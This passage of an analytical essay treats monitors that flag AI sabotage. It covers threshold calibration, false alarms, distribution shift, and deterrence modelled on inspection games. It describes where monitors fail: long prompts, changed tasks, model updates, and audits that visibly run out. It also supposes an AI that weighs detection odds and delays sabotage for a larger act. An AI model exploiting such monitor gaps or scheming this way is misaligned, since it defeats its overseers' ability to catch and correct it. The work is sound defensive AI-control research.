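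Operators who don't want to put probabilities on the three cases can use minimax regret, which means choosing the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. In this example, they would audit about 5.3% of actions, and their regret would be at most $4.7 million. Averaging gives a similar answer, but only because the three cases were equally likely. If the operator thought the $100 million case had a 5% chance, the $10 million case 50% and the $1 million case 45%, averaging would again lead to auditing about 1.6%, while minimax regret would stay at 5.3% because it doesn't use the probabilities.

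Minimax regret also depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the operator added a case with losses of $1 billion, the minimax choice would jump to about 22% of actions, even if that case was far-fetched. Averaging seems better when people can give even rough probabilities. Minimax regret is more useful for checking how badly a chosen threshold could turn out.

If the team can audit only 0.1% of actions, the range matters mainly for deciding how many auditors to hire.

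### Choosing a monitor before the costs are known

A company may have to buy a monitor before it knows its costs, and adjust the threshold later. In that case, it needs to compare monitors over a range of cost-loss ratios, using each monitor's best threshold at each ratio.

One way is to draw cost curves, which plot a monitor's expected loss against the relative cost of a false alarm. Each threshold gives a straight line, and the best threshold at any relative cost is the one with the lowest line. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares cost curves with the decision curves that medical researchers use to plot net benefit. It focuses on Brier curves, a type of cost curve that plots the expected loss from taking the model's probabilities at face value and acting whenever one exceeds the cost ratio. The gap between a Brier curve and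 the lowest possible cost curve shows how much recalibrating the scores could by itself reduce expected loss.

If one monitor has the lower curve across the whole plausible range, the company should choose it. If the curves cross, it needs some kind of average. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose averaging regret over a bounded range of cost-loss ratios, from *a* to *b*. They measure regret against perfect decisions, which comes to the same thing when comparing monitors. For scores that are probabilities, they derive a shortcut:

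1. Raise any score below *a* to *a*, and lower any score above *b* to *b*.
2. Take the average squared difference between these scores and the outcomes, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't.
3. Do the same with perfect scores of 0 and 1, clipped to the same range, and subtract the result.

This equals the average regret up to a constant factor. Clipping removes differences between scores that wouldn't change a decision at any ratio between *a* and *b*.

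Flores and colleagues tried this on models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines differ on whether doctors should offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model the researchers adapted to a 2% threshold had a worse ordinary Brier score than its rivals, 0.0415 against 0.0263. But its average regret between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower, so a hospital that chose by the ordinary score would have picked a worse model for this decision.

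To choose *a* and *b*, Flores and colleagues suggest asking which thresholds would be unreasonably low or high. A company might decide that it would be absurd to interrupt an engineer over a 1 in 10 million chance of sabotage or to ignore a 1 in 100 chance. A uniform average over that range would give 90% of the weight to ratios above 1 in 1,000. Flores and colleagues also derive a version based on log loss, which seems to suit AI sabotage better because it gives nearly equal weight to each factor of ten at such small ratios.

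Averaging across thresholds can also mislead. Millard and colleagues show that decision curves and Brier curves always favour the same model at any single threshold, but that their averages depend on which costs are held constant. Decision curves fix the cost of missing a case, while Brier curves fix the sum of the costs of the two kinds of error. Neither assumption suits an operator who knows roughly what an audit costs and is mainly unsure about *L*.

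The table shows how much this can matter for the two bell-curve monitors from earlier, one with equally spread scores and one with bunched sabotage scores. It gives each monitor's saving over the better fixed policy, in millions of dollars per million actions, at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. In the first pair of columns, *L* is fixed at $1 million and *C* varies, and in the second pair, *C* is fixed at $100 and *L* varies.

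| *r* | *L* fixed: equal spread | *L* fixed: bunched | *C* fixed: equal spread | *C* fixed: bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 76 | 77 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.4 | 0.5 | 41 | 55 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.7 | 40 | 45 |

Both halves of the table use the same ratios, and at each ratio the same monitor is better in both halves. But the monitor with equally spread scores has the higher average if *L* is fixed, and the other monitor does if *C* is fixed. Flores and colleagues fix the cost of a missed case in their formula and list this among its limitations. An operator who is unsure mainly about *L* should instead hold *C* constant and average the savings in dollars.

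## Will a threshold set on test data hold in deployment?

An operator who knows every cost exactly can still end up at the wrong operating point, because the threshold is set on past data and applied to new actions. In the running example, the best threshold flags about 1.6% of honest actions, for a *V* of 0.41. If that share doubled in deployment and the hit rate stayed the same, *V* would drop to 0.26. If it quadrupled, acting on the monitor would be worse than ignoring it.

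Gao tested whether thresholds maintain their intended false-alarm rates. The monitors were probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations.

### Four tests with locked thresholds

Each test had a different target event. On Models Under Pressure, a set of user requests, the probes were used to detect high-stakes situations. On LASR, a set of requests to a small Llama model, they predicted whether the model would refuse, before it had written a word. On AgentDojo, which exposes agents to prompt injections, they predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instruction. On ST-WebAgentBench, they predicted whether an agent working in a web browser would fail at its task.

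Gao fitted the probes on one group of cases and used a separate group to set two thresholds, one for at most 5% false alarms and one for at most 10%, each with 95% confidence. Gao then applied the thresholds unchanged to the test cases. The table gives the results for monitors that combined a probe with a classifier of the visible text. "Negative" cases lack the target event, so they correspond to honest actions.

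| Test | Negative cases for calibration | AUROC | False alarms and hits, 5% setting | False alarms and hits, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.96 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.93 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

The results were worst on AgentDojo. One of Gao's secondary monitors, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 positive cases. At the 10% setting, the combined monitor in the table raised false alarms in 15 of the 75 negative cases (20%), and the main probe alone did so in 14 (18.7%).

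Gao labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support because it had 38 positive cases and the plan required at least 40. The test also covers only one kind of attack and one 7-billion-parameter model. Still, if a monitor catches none of 38 independent cases, its true hit rate is below about 8% with 95% confidence, so two more cases would have made little difference.

The definition of a case matters more. Each AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. This definition suits a system that retries its tasks, but not one that runs each task once. When Gao recalibrated using only the first attempt at each task, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% setting was 11.8% instead of 20%. But this left only 34 negative and 14 positive cases, and the hit rate ranged from 0% to 96% depending on which of the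 ten attempts Gao used.

Gao separates three possible reasons for a disappointing result: there are too few negative cases to certify a threshold, no threshold would catch enough of the target cases, or the new cases differ from the ones used for calibration. ST-WebAgentBench had too few negative cases. Models Under Pressure and LASR had enough, but too many of their target cases had ordinary scores. On AgentDojo, thresholds set for 10% false alarms did not hold that rate on new cases.

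### How many honest cases does a threshold need?

If a threshold is set at the score that 5% of the honest test cases exceed, there is about a 50% chance that its true false-alarm rate is above 5%, because a random sample is about as likely to understate the rate as to overstate it. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 cases in the class that corresponds to honest actions. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%.

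To be safer, the operator has to choose a stricter threshold. The strictest one that the data can supply is the highest honest score, with an alarm only for scores above it. Suppose there are *n* independent honest cases and the limit on false alarms is α. This threshold is too low only if none of the *n* scores fell in the top α of the honest distribution. Each score misses that region with probability 1 − α, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. An operator who accepts at most a chance δ of this mistake needs

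*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For δ = 5%, this is about 3/α, for the same reason that a clean record of *N* cases puts the base rate below 3/*N*.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of guarantee with a weaker one, which keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Its formula for the weaker guarantee implies a minimum of 1/α − 1 cases.

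| Limit on false alarms | Honest cases needed for 95% confidence | Honest cases needed for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

Schirmer and colleagues found that the weaker guarantee, which sets a less cautious threshold, allowed more hits. But an operator who calibrates once draws only one calibration set, so the stronger guarantee seems better for a threshold that will stay in place for months.

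The minimum of 59 honest cases is enough to certify a threshold, but a larger sample allows a better one. In the bell-curve model, setting the threshold at the highest of 59 honest scores typically gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%, and the monitor catches 53% of the sabotage. With 1,000 honest cases, the operator could safely use the 39th-highest score, which would typically give a false-alarm rate of 3.9% and catch 71% of the sabotage. An operator who knew the honest distribution exactly could allow a false-alarm rate of 5% and catch 75%.

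Most operators can get honest cases easily, because nearly all ordinary traffic is honest. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 2,995 actions has only a 3% chance of containing any sabotage. Making sure the cases are independent is harder. Gao's test set for ST-WebAgentBench contained 2,237 browser actions, but only 28 separate task templates with negative cases. The calibration set had 23 such templates, and even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate needs 29, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao warns against reading the lack of alarms as a false-alarm rate of zero.

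Examples of sabotage are much scarcer. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) applies the same minimum sample size to each class separately. An operator would need at least 29 independent examples of sabotage to certify that a monitor misses at most 10% of it, even if the monitor caught all of them.

More calibration data also can't separate scores that overlap. On LASR, Gao later moved more of the data into calibration, but the monitor still fell short of Gao's minimum hit rate of 80%. Changing what the probe learns may help more. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a LASR probe to rank well only where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The method isn't dependable yet, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version for the 5% setting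 reduced the hit rate from 72% to 57%.

### Many chances for one false alarm

A certified rate applies only to whatever counted as one case during calibration. If that was a single step, the chance of a false alarm grows over a task, as in the earlier example where 5% per step became 40% over ten independent steps. The operator can compensate by setting a lower false-alarm rate per step, but the monitor will then catch less sabotage. The last column of the table uses the bell-curve model and assumes that sabotage shows up in only one step.

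| Steps per task | Honest tasks with an alarm, at 5% per step | Rate per step that keeps this at 5% | Hit rate at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 75% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.51% | 41% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% | 32% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.10% | 23% |

Steps in a real task are rarely independent, because an unusual but honest task may trigger alarms at many of its steps. Gao notes that without an assumption about how alarms at different steps are related, we can say only that the alarm rate per task is between one and *n* times the rate per step.

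Suppose the million actions in the running example came from 20,000 tasks of 50 actions each, and the monitor flags 0.1% of honest actions. Between 20 and 1,000 tasks could then have a false alarm, and the number would be about 976 if false alarms were independent across actions. An operator who mistook 0.1% for the share of tasks with a false alarm would plan for 20 audits.

The operator should therefore count alarms in the same unit that auditors review. If auditors review a whole task whenever any of its steps triggers an alarm, the operator should take the highest score in each honest task and set the threshold from those scores. This requires no assumption about how the steps within a task are related. Schirmer and colleagues count false alarms this way, once per complete output. If auditors check only the flagged command, the operator should use the false alarm rate per action to predict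 audit costs.

One alarm can also cause others. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that help plan machine maintenance. The monitor leaves rejected stretches of data out of its history, so one rejection can lead to more. A threshold calibrated on separate stretches missed its 5% target for false alarms, while calibration on complete histories from similar machines kept the average rate between 2.1% and 3.4%. Operators whose agents react to being flagged, for instance by retrying the same command, should likewise calibrate with the whole system running.

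### When new cases differ from the old ones

The main AgentDojo probe's threshold for 10% false alarms was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, about four of the 75 negative ones would have exceeded the threshold on average. Instead, 14 did, and Gao calculates that 14 or more would do so by chance only 0.17% of the time. The two sets of cases came from the same benchmark and agent but from different user tasks, and that difference seems to have been enough to invalidate the calibration.

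An overall rate can hide differences between kinds of work. At the 5% setting, Gao's text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in the messaging app Slack, although the 14% reflects only two cases.

Real users' prompts differ from benchmark tasks much more than one set of benchmark tasks differs from another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these harmless prompts, depending on which of four language models it was reading. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the small sample size was not the cause.

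Recalibrating on real prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but with one of the models, Llama-2, it also cut the average hit rate across twelve kinds of attack from 97% to 57%. The 97% rate had depended on a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

A threshold that gives no false alarms in calibration can still give many when the inputs change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied guardrails that compare pieces of text. Its thresholds gave no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models, which implies with 95% confidence a false-alarm rate below about 1.5% for new replies of the same kind. On honest requests with new templates and document formats, the two models' false-alarm rates were 7.8% and 35.9%.

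Prompt length alone can change the false-alarm rate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for requests that would help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose thresholds on short prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack (a *k* of 10). When they tested the probes on honest prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 82%, depending on the probe's design.

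The probe with the 82% rate had flagged only 1.1% of ordinary short prompts. It bases its score on the highest-scoring tokens, so a longer prompt presumably gives it more chances to raise an alarm, just as a longer task does. The probe with no false alarms uses a weighted average over the whole prompt, and it missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

The monitored model may change even if its tasks stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and then updated the models. After fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, the probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in only 1% to 3% of cases. Switching to a different model can be worse. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM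 Agent Failures* (2026) reports that when a monitor was moved from a Qwen model to a Llama model, its AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance, compared with 0.89 after recalibration on the Llama model.

Hit rates are no easier to carry over from test data to deployment. Debsarkar and Nahata found that the share of backdoors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate depends strongly on how the test programs were made.

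### Keeping the threshold up to date

An operator should recalibrate a benchmark threshold on live traffic before relying on it, and again whenever the model, its tools or its tasks change. Operators who rank recent actions by suspicion and audit from the top until the budget runs out already recalibrate for false alarms. A fixed threshold is riskier, but a system may need one if it has to hold a suspicious command immediately.

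Duan fixed all 111 of the outdated probes in one set of tests without labelled examples, by realigning the updated model's activations with the original ones. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for signs of misalignment while a model is in training. On a new model it missed every case, and refitting it on that model's own data reduced the misses to 16%. But recalibration did not make the monitor reliable when training started from a model that was already misaligned. Live traffic is a good substitute for honest traffic only if sabotage is rare, because an operator who recalibrated on the actions of a model that misbehaved often would be treating that behaviour as normal.

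*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that a statistical guarantee gives no warning when its assumptions fail. Tracking the share of actions flagged can provide that warning before any actions have been audited. When sabotage is rare, this share is almost the same as the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the operator in the running example expects ten flags a day. If nothing has changed, the chance of getting 20 or more in a day is about 1 in 300, so a doubling would be noticeable within a day or two. A 20% rise would take about 18 days to produce equally strong evidence. If the operator adjusts the threshold to keep the number of flags constant, a change would show up in the threshold instead.

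The flag rate is almost useless for tracking how much sabotage the monitor catches. With a budget of 1,000 audits, about two of the 1,000 flagged actions are sabotage, so if the monitor stopped detecting sabotage altogether, the number of flags would fall by only about two.

**Randomly auditing some unflagged actions can provide fresh evidence from deployment.** *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) argues that analysis of past test data cannot supply missing facts about deployment, so the operator needs fresh evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether researchers still understand the work that AI does for them, and recommends choosing some of these audits at random so that trends are visible. It calculates that if 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

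This is the same formula as the one for the minimum number of honest cases, with the failure rate in place of α. Auditors need to check 299 unflagged actions to have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of them. A few hundred random audits can therefore reveal that a monitor has stopped working on some common kind of task, but they are far too few to measure the base rate of sabotage.

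The operator can also use early results to decide where to look next. For example, *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited 650 LinkedIn records labelled by an AI model and found 73 that the model had wrongly left unflagged and 14 that it had wrongly flagged. It therefore recommends concentrating the next audit round on unflagged records.

The random sample should also include actions that never reached the monitor. Anthropic used an AI agent to find transcripts for its first cybersecurity incident scan, and the agent missed a set in which Claude had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

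## What if the monitored AI responds to the threshold?

An AI system that considers its chances of getting caught might commit less sabotage if its operator audits more, whereas buying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain. The base rate *s* would then depend on the threshold, but every calculation so far has treated *s* as constant.

### How much detection is enough to deter sabotage?

Suppose that, compared with working honestly, an AI system gains *g* from an act of sabotage that the operator misses and loses *p* from one that the operator catches. (Here *p* is a penalty, not a probability.) If the operator catches sabotage with probability *H*, the AI's expected gain from an attempt is

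(1 − *H*)*g* − *Hp*

Sabotage doesn't pay if this is negative, which happens when

*H* > *g*/(*g* + *p*)

If the penalty equals the gain, the operator has to catch more than half of all attempts. If the penalty is nine times the gain, catching a little over 10% is enough. An AI that faces no penalty will try at any hit rate below 100%. *H* has to cover the whole chain here, including the audit, because a flag that the auditor wrongly dismisses leads to no penalty.

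Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty and might break it. He then adds false alarms. If a false alarm costs an honest AI *f*, the condition becomes

*H* > (*g* + *Ff*)/(*g* + *p*)

False alarms make deterrence harder because they reduce the reward for honesty. If an operator shuts an AI down at every flag, *f* equals *p*. If *p* also equals *g*, a 1% false-alarm rate raises the required hit rate from 50% to 50.5%, and a 20% rate raises it to 60%.

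Avenhaus also considers an inspector who can choose the false-alarm rate, and therefore the threshold, and credibly announce it. The inspector does best with the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters. In the running example, suppose ten of the million actions give the AI an opportunity for sabotage, and it takes all ten unless deterred. The table uses the bell-curve model and ignores the cost to the AI of false alarms.

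| Penalty | Hit rate needed | Honest actions flagged | Cost of auditing the flags | Cost of random audits that deter equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9*g* | 10% | 0.015% | $15,000 | $10 million |
| 3*g* | 25% | 0.13% | $133,000 | $25 million |
| *g* | 50% | 1.0% | $1.0 million | $50 million |
| *g*/3 | 75% | 4.9% | $4.9 million | $75 million |
| *g*/9 | 90% | 15% | $15 million | $90 million |

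If the AI ignored the threshold, the operator's best policy would cost $5.9 million. Deterrence costs less than that in every row except the last, where the operator should accept some sabotage and use the ordinary cost-loss threshold.

Getting the threshold slightly wrong can be expensive. If *p* = *g*, a hit rate of 51% deters all sabotage and costs about $1.1 million, whereas a hit rate of 49% deters none and costs about $6 million in audits and losses. An operator who can only guess at *p*/*g* should therefore set the threshold lower than the guess implies. The cost-loss threshold is a reasonable hedge. It catches 57% of sabotage, which is enough to deter any AI whose penalty is more than about three-quarters of its gain. It costs $1.6 million in total if deterrence works and only $5.9 million if it doesn't.

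The required hit rate also rises with what the AI stands to gain. Avenhaus reports that in arms control, inspectors should put the most effort where violations are most profitable, and that violations concentrate there too. If the penalty is nine times the gain from an ordinary act, an act with three times that gain requires a hit rate of 25% instead of 10%. In the bell-curve model, that means flagging almost nine times as many honest actions of that kind.

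### Why neither side can settle on a fixed plan

The table assumes that the operator announces a policy and sticks to it. Without that assumption, neither side has a stable plan. If the operator audits everything, the AI stays honest. The audits are then a waste of money, so the operator stops auditing, and the AI gains from sabotage again.

Game theorists first studied this problem for arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The usual solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

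Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket inspections in Munich. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In the model, passengers are indifferent between paying and not paying the fare when the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine. The transport authority is indifferent between checking and not checking when the share of passengers who don't pay equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €2, a fine of €40 and a cost of €1 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% would travel without a ticket. The fines would then exactly cover the cost of the checks.

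According to Avenhaus, Munich was checking about as many passengers as the model recommends. He suggests the fines fell short partly because the checks weren't fully random and regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors. But fines are a poor measure of what inspectors achieve, because if they checked everyone, everyone would pay and there would be no fines.

For an operator without a monitor, the same reasoning gives two results. The AI is indifferent when the operator audits a share *g*/(*g* + *p*) of actions. The operator is indifferent when *sL* = *C*, or

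*s* = *C*/*L* = *r*

If opportunities for sabotage are plentiful, the base rate in the running example would therefore be 1 in 10,000, ten times the rate assumed so far. This is also the rate at which a monitor's relative value *V* is highest.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty for sabotage is harsher, the operator audits less, so the rate of sabotage stays the same. This follows from assuming that the operator can't commit to an audit rate.

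The operator can lower its total cost by committing to an audit rate in advance. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) models an inspector who announces the odds of an inspection beforehand. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (Van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) describes the effect in a game between a firm and a worker who may shirk. If the firm commits to inspecting slightly more often than in the mixed equilibrium, the worker stops shirking altogether. In the running example, with random audits and *p* = *g*, the operator would spend about $50 million on a million actions with commitment, compared with $100 million in audits and losses without it.

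The commitment is hard to keep. Once sabotage has stopped, every audit finds nothing, and a manager who judges audits by what they find will want to cut them.

Commitment also fails if the inspections visibly run out. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and faces someone who can count them. If the inspector commits to the right inspection probabilities, the other side obeys the rules while any inspections remain and breaks them afterwards. With three inspections for ten periods and a penalty equal to the reward for a single violation, von Stengel's formulas give a 26% chance of an inspection in the first period and a 48% chance that the inspections will run out before the last period. An operator with ten audits a day should therefore avoid revealing when the day's audits are finished.

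Von Stengel shows that the best probability of inspecting depends on how many periods and inspections remain, but not on how many violations have already succeeded. This is convenient for operators because the inspector can follow the policy without knowing how many violations went undetected.

### Does a monitor's value come from detection or deterrence?

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, applied this kind of analysis to intrusion detectors. They found that a detector deters hackers and has positive value only if its hit rate exceeds a critical level, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. Below that level, it encourages hackers and leaves the firm worse off. They attribute the positive value to deterrence rather than to better detection in itself. A firm that configures the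 detector optimally for its circumstances never gets negative value from it.

*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) gives formulas for a closely related model in which the firm can't commit to an audit rate. The critical hit rate is again *g*/(*g* + *p*). The results are easiest to understand through the cost-loss model's two conditions, which require *r* to be above the residual rate and below the precision for a monitor to have value.

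Suppose the monitor's hit rate is above the critical level. The operator audits flagged actions just often enough to leave the AI indifferent, and ignores the rest. Sabotage settles at the rate where precision equals *r*, so that

*s*/(1 − *s*) = [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × (*F*/*H*)

A monitor that catches 50% of sabotage with 1% false alarms reduces the base rate of sabotage from 1 in 10,000 actions to about 1 in 500,000. At that rate, auditing a flagged action only just pays for itself. The operator still gains a great deal from the monitor because sabotage is so much rarer, which cuts the total cost for a million actions from $100 million to about $2 million.

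If the penalty is only a third of the gain, the critical level is 75%. Auditing every flag from the same monitor then isn't enough to deter sabotage, so the operator also has to audit some unflagged actions. But unflagged actions are safer than average, and auditing them isn't worthwhile until the residual rate reaches *r*. Sabotage can therefore rise to about 198 acts per million actions, compared with 100 without a monitor.

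If audits prevented all the damage, this increase would cost the operator nothing overall, because better-targeted audits would offset it. But if each act also did $1 million of damage that no audit could prevent, the extra 98 acts would leave the operator $98 million worse off than with no monitor. In Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu's model, the loss comes from damage that audits can't prevent and from lost business from honest users.

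They split a detector's value into two parts. The first is the benefit of showing the firm where to look, which is always positive if hackers' behaviour stays the same. The second is the effect of hackers changing their behaviour in response to the detector. This adds to the first benefit if the hit rate is above the critical level, but harms the firm by more than that benefit if the hit rate is below it.

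The best setting has a hit rate of exactly *g*/(*g* + *p*). A stricter threshold, with a lower hit rate, fails to deter sabotage, while a looser one lowers *H*/*F* and raises the equilibrium rate of sabotage. Avenhaus's inspector would announce the same operating point if false alarms did the other side no harm.

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu also consider a firewall, which blocks suspicious outsiders but doesn't deter them because it doesn't punish them. In one of their examples, the best firewall setting stops 55% of illegitimate outside users when the firewall is used alone and 49% when there is a detector behind it. With default settings, a firewall and a detector can even be worth less together than one of them alone, though each is useful by itself. An operator who adds an automatic block in front of a monitor should therefore reconsider both thresholds.

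These results rely on the strong assumptions that the firm always enforces the penalty, that hackers know roughly how the firm has set its detector, and that the game is played only once. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that a detector may be worth less in practice if penalties are hard to enforce.

### Can the cost-loss model include a response?

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared game theory with decision theory, which assumes that a detector's settings don't influence hackers. Firms usually had lower costs with game theory, but decision theory did as well or better when the two methods gave similar settings. Decision theory also needs only an estimate of how likely an attack is, which they consider easier to get than the hacker's gains and penalties. For AI sabotage, this isn't much of an advantage because the observed base rates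 are too uncertain.

In a reply to *Configuration of Detection Software*, a later version of this comparison, Van Binsbergen and Marx argue that decision analysis can handle an adversary who moves second, as long as the analyst predicts the adversary's response to each choice. A single pass through a decision tree can't find a mixed equilibrium when both sides move at once. But an operator who sets a threshold and keeps to it moves first, so the cost-loss model still works if *s* becomes a function of the threshold.

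Suppose the operator has no idea how much detection it would take to deter the AI, and treats every required hit rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The expected base rate is then the original rate multiplied by 1 − *H*, and the expected expense per action is roughly

*C* × *F* + *sL* × (1 − *H*)²

In the running example, the best threshold now flags 1.4% of actions instead of 1.6%, and the expected expense falls from $5.9 million to $3.4 million. The threshold hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. A higher hit rate deters more sabotage, but it also leaves less for further audits to catch.

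The AI's response matters more for a team with few auditors. At a budget of 0.1%, the last audit averts about $1,370 in expected losses, compared with $884 when the AI doesn't respond. An operator who ignores deterrence may therefore choose a good threshold but hire too few auditors.

### Should the operator wait for a second signal?

Some responses are too expensive to use at the first flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the base-rate problem that Axelsson described and proposes waiting-time policies, which specify how long to wait after a signal before acting on it.

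A dynamic programme finds the best waiting time by working out the best action at each moment, allowing for what may happen later. Since this is often hard to implement, the paper also develops a simpler, "myopic" policy. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than policies in common use, including "m-strike" rules, which respond after a set number of signals.

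Waiting can help. For example, suppose 1 in 100,000 agents is a saboteur, and each flag independently multiplies the odds that an agent is a saboteur by 50.

| Flags in a row | Chance that the agent is a saboteur |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 41 |
| 3 | 56% |

With $1 million at stake, a $100 audit is worthwhile after the first flag. Shutting the agent down costs $100,000, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of losing the $1 million exceeds 10%, which takes three flags. In practice it might take more, because flags from the same task are rarely independent.

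Waiting also weakens deterrence. If nothing happens until the third flag, an agent can commit a single act of sabotage without consequences. The operator can avoid this by auditing immediately and waiting only before more expensive responses.

### Would an AI system be deterred?

Deterrence requires an AI to have fairly stable goals, some idea of how likely it is to get caught, and something to lose, but the monitored AI may lack any of these.

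Some harmful actions involve no weighing of risks. In the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. An AI that does harm because it has misunderstood its situation may respond to clearer instructions, but probably not to a higher audit rate. The base rate of that kind of behaviour, like the weather, mostly doesn't respond to the threshold, so the ordinary cost-loss model is appropriate. Audits can still reduce the base rate if the operator uses the findings to fix the model.

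An AI responds to the audit rate it believes in, which may not be the real one. People learn how often inspections happen by being inspected. A model that doesn't remember its previous tasks can't learn this way, so it would have to rely on its training or on what the operator tells it. It might not believe the operator, especially if it has been given false information in tests.

The penalty is the hardest requirement to meet. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection won't deter a violator who doesn't expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* reaches a similar conclusion from a model of terrorists' decisions. Inspecting some containers may be enough if the defender can credibly threaten severe retaliation, but otherwise deterrence would probably require inspecting all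 of them.

Shutting down or retraining an AI penalizes it only if it cares about what it would lose. If an AI values staying in operation only because it can commit more sabotage, operating honestly is worth nothing to it, so the risk of being shut down gives it no reason to give up sabotage altogether.

The AI may have a reason to delay, though. Suppose it could commit a minor act now and a major one later, with the same chance *H* of getting caught each time, and the operator would shut it down if it were caught. The minor act is worth the risk only if its gain is more than *H* times the gain from the major one. With a hit rate of 22%, the AI would pass up any minor act worth less than 22% of the major one. The operator would see less sabotage, but the average loss per act would rise, so anyone who lowers *s* should also re-estimate *L*.

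Copies of a model may also respond to the threshold in highly correlated ways. If thousands of them reason in the same way, a small change in the threshold could deter all of them or none. For these reasons, an operator shouldn't count on deterrence to justify a stricter threshold. It is safer to choose a threshold that would make sense even without deterrence.

### Estimate the chance of an attack, or assume one?

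If the base rate of attacks is uncertain and may change with the threshold, an analyst can either keep estimating it or assume that an attack will come and ask how likely the monitor is to catch it.

People who use an expected base rate can compare the cost of audits with the losses they avert and with the cost of other safeguards, and can conclude that a monitor isn't worth having. Merrick and McLay (2010) describe such a case in the screening of cargo for radioactive material. In an expected-cost analysis, delays from frequent false alarms outweighed any reduction in the chance of an attack. But a low estimate of the base rate can justify doing very little, which an adversary might exploit.

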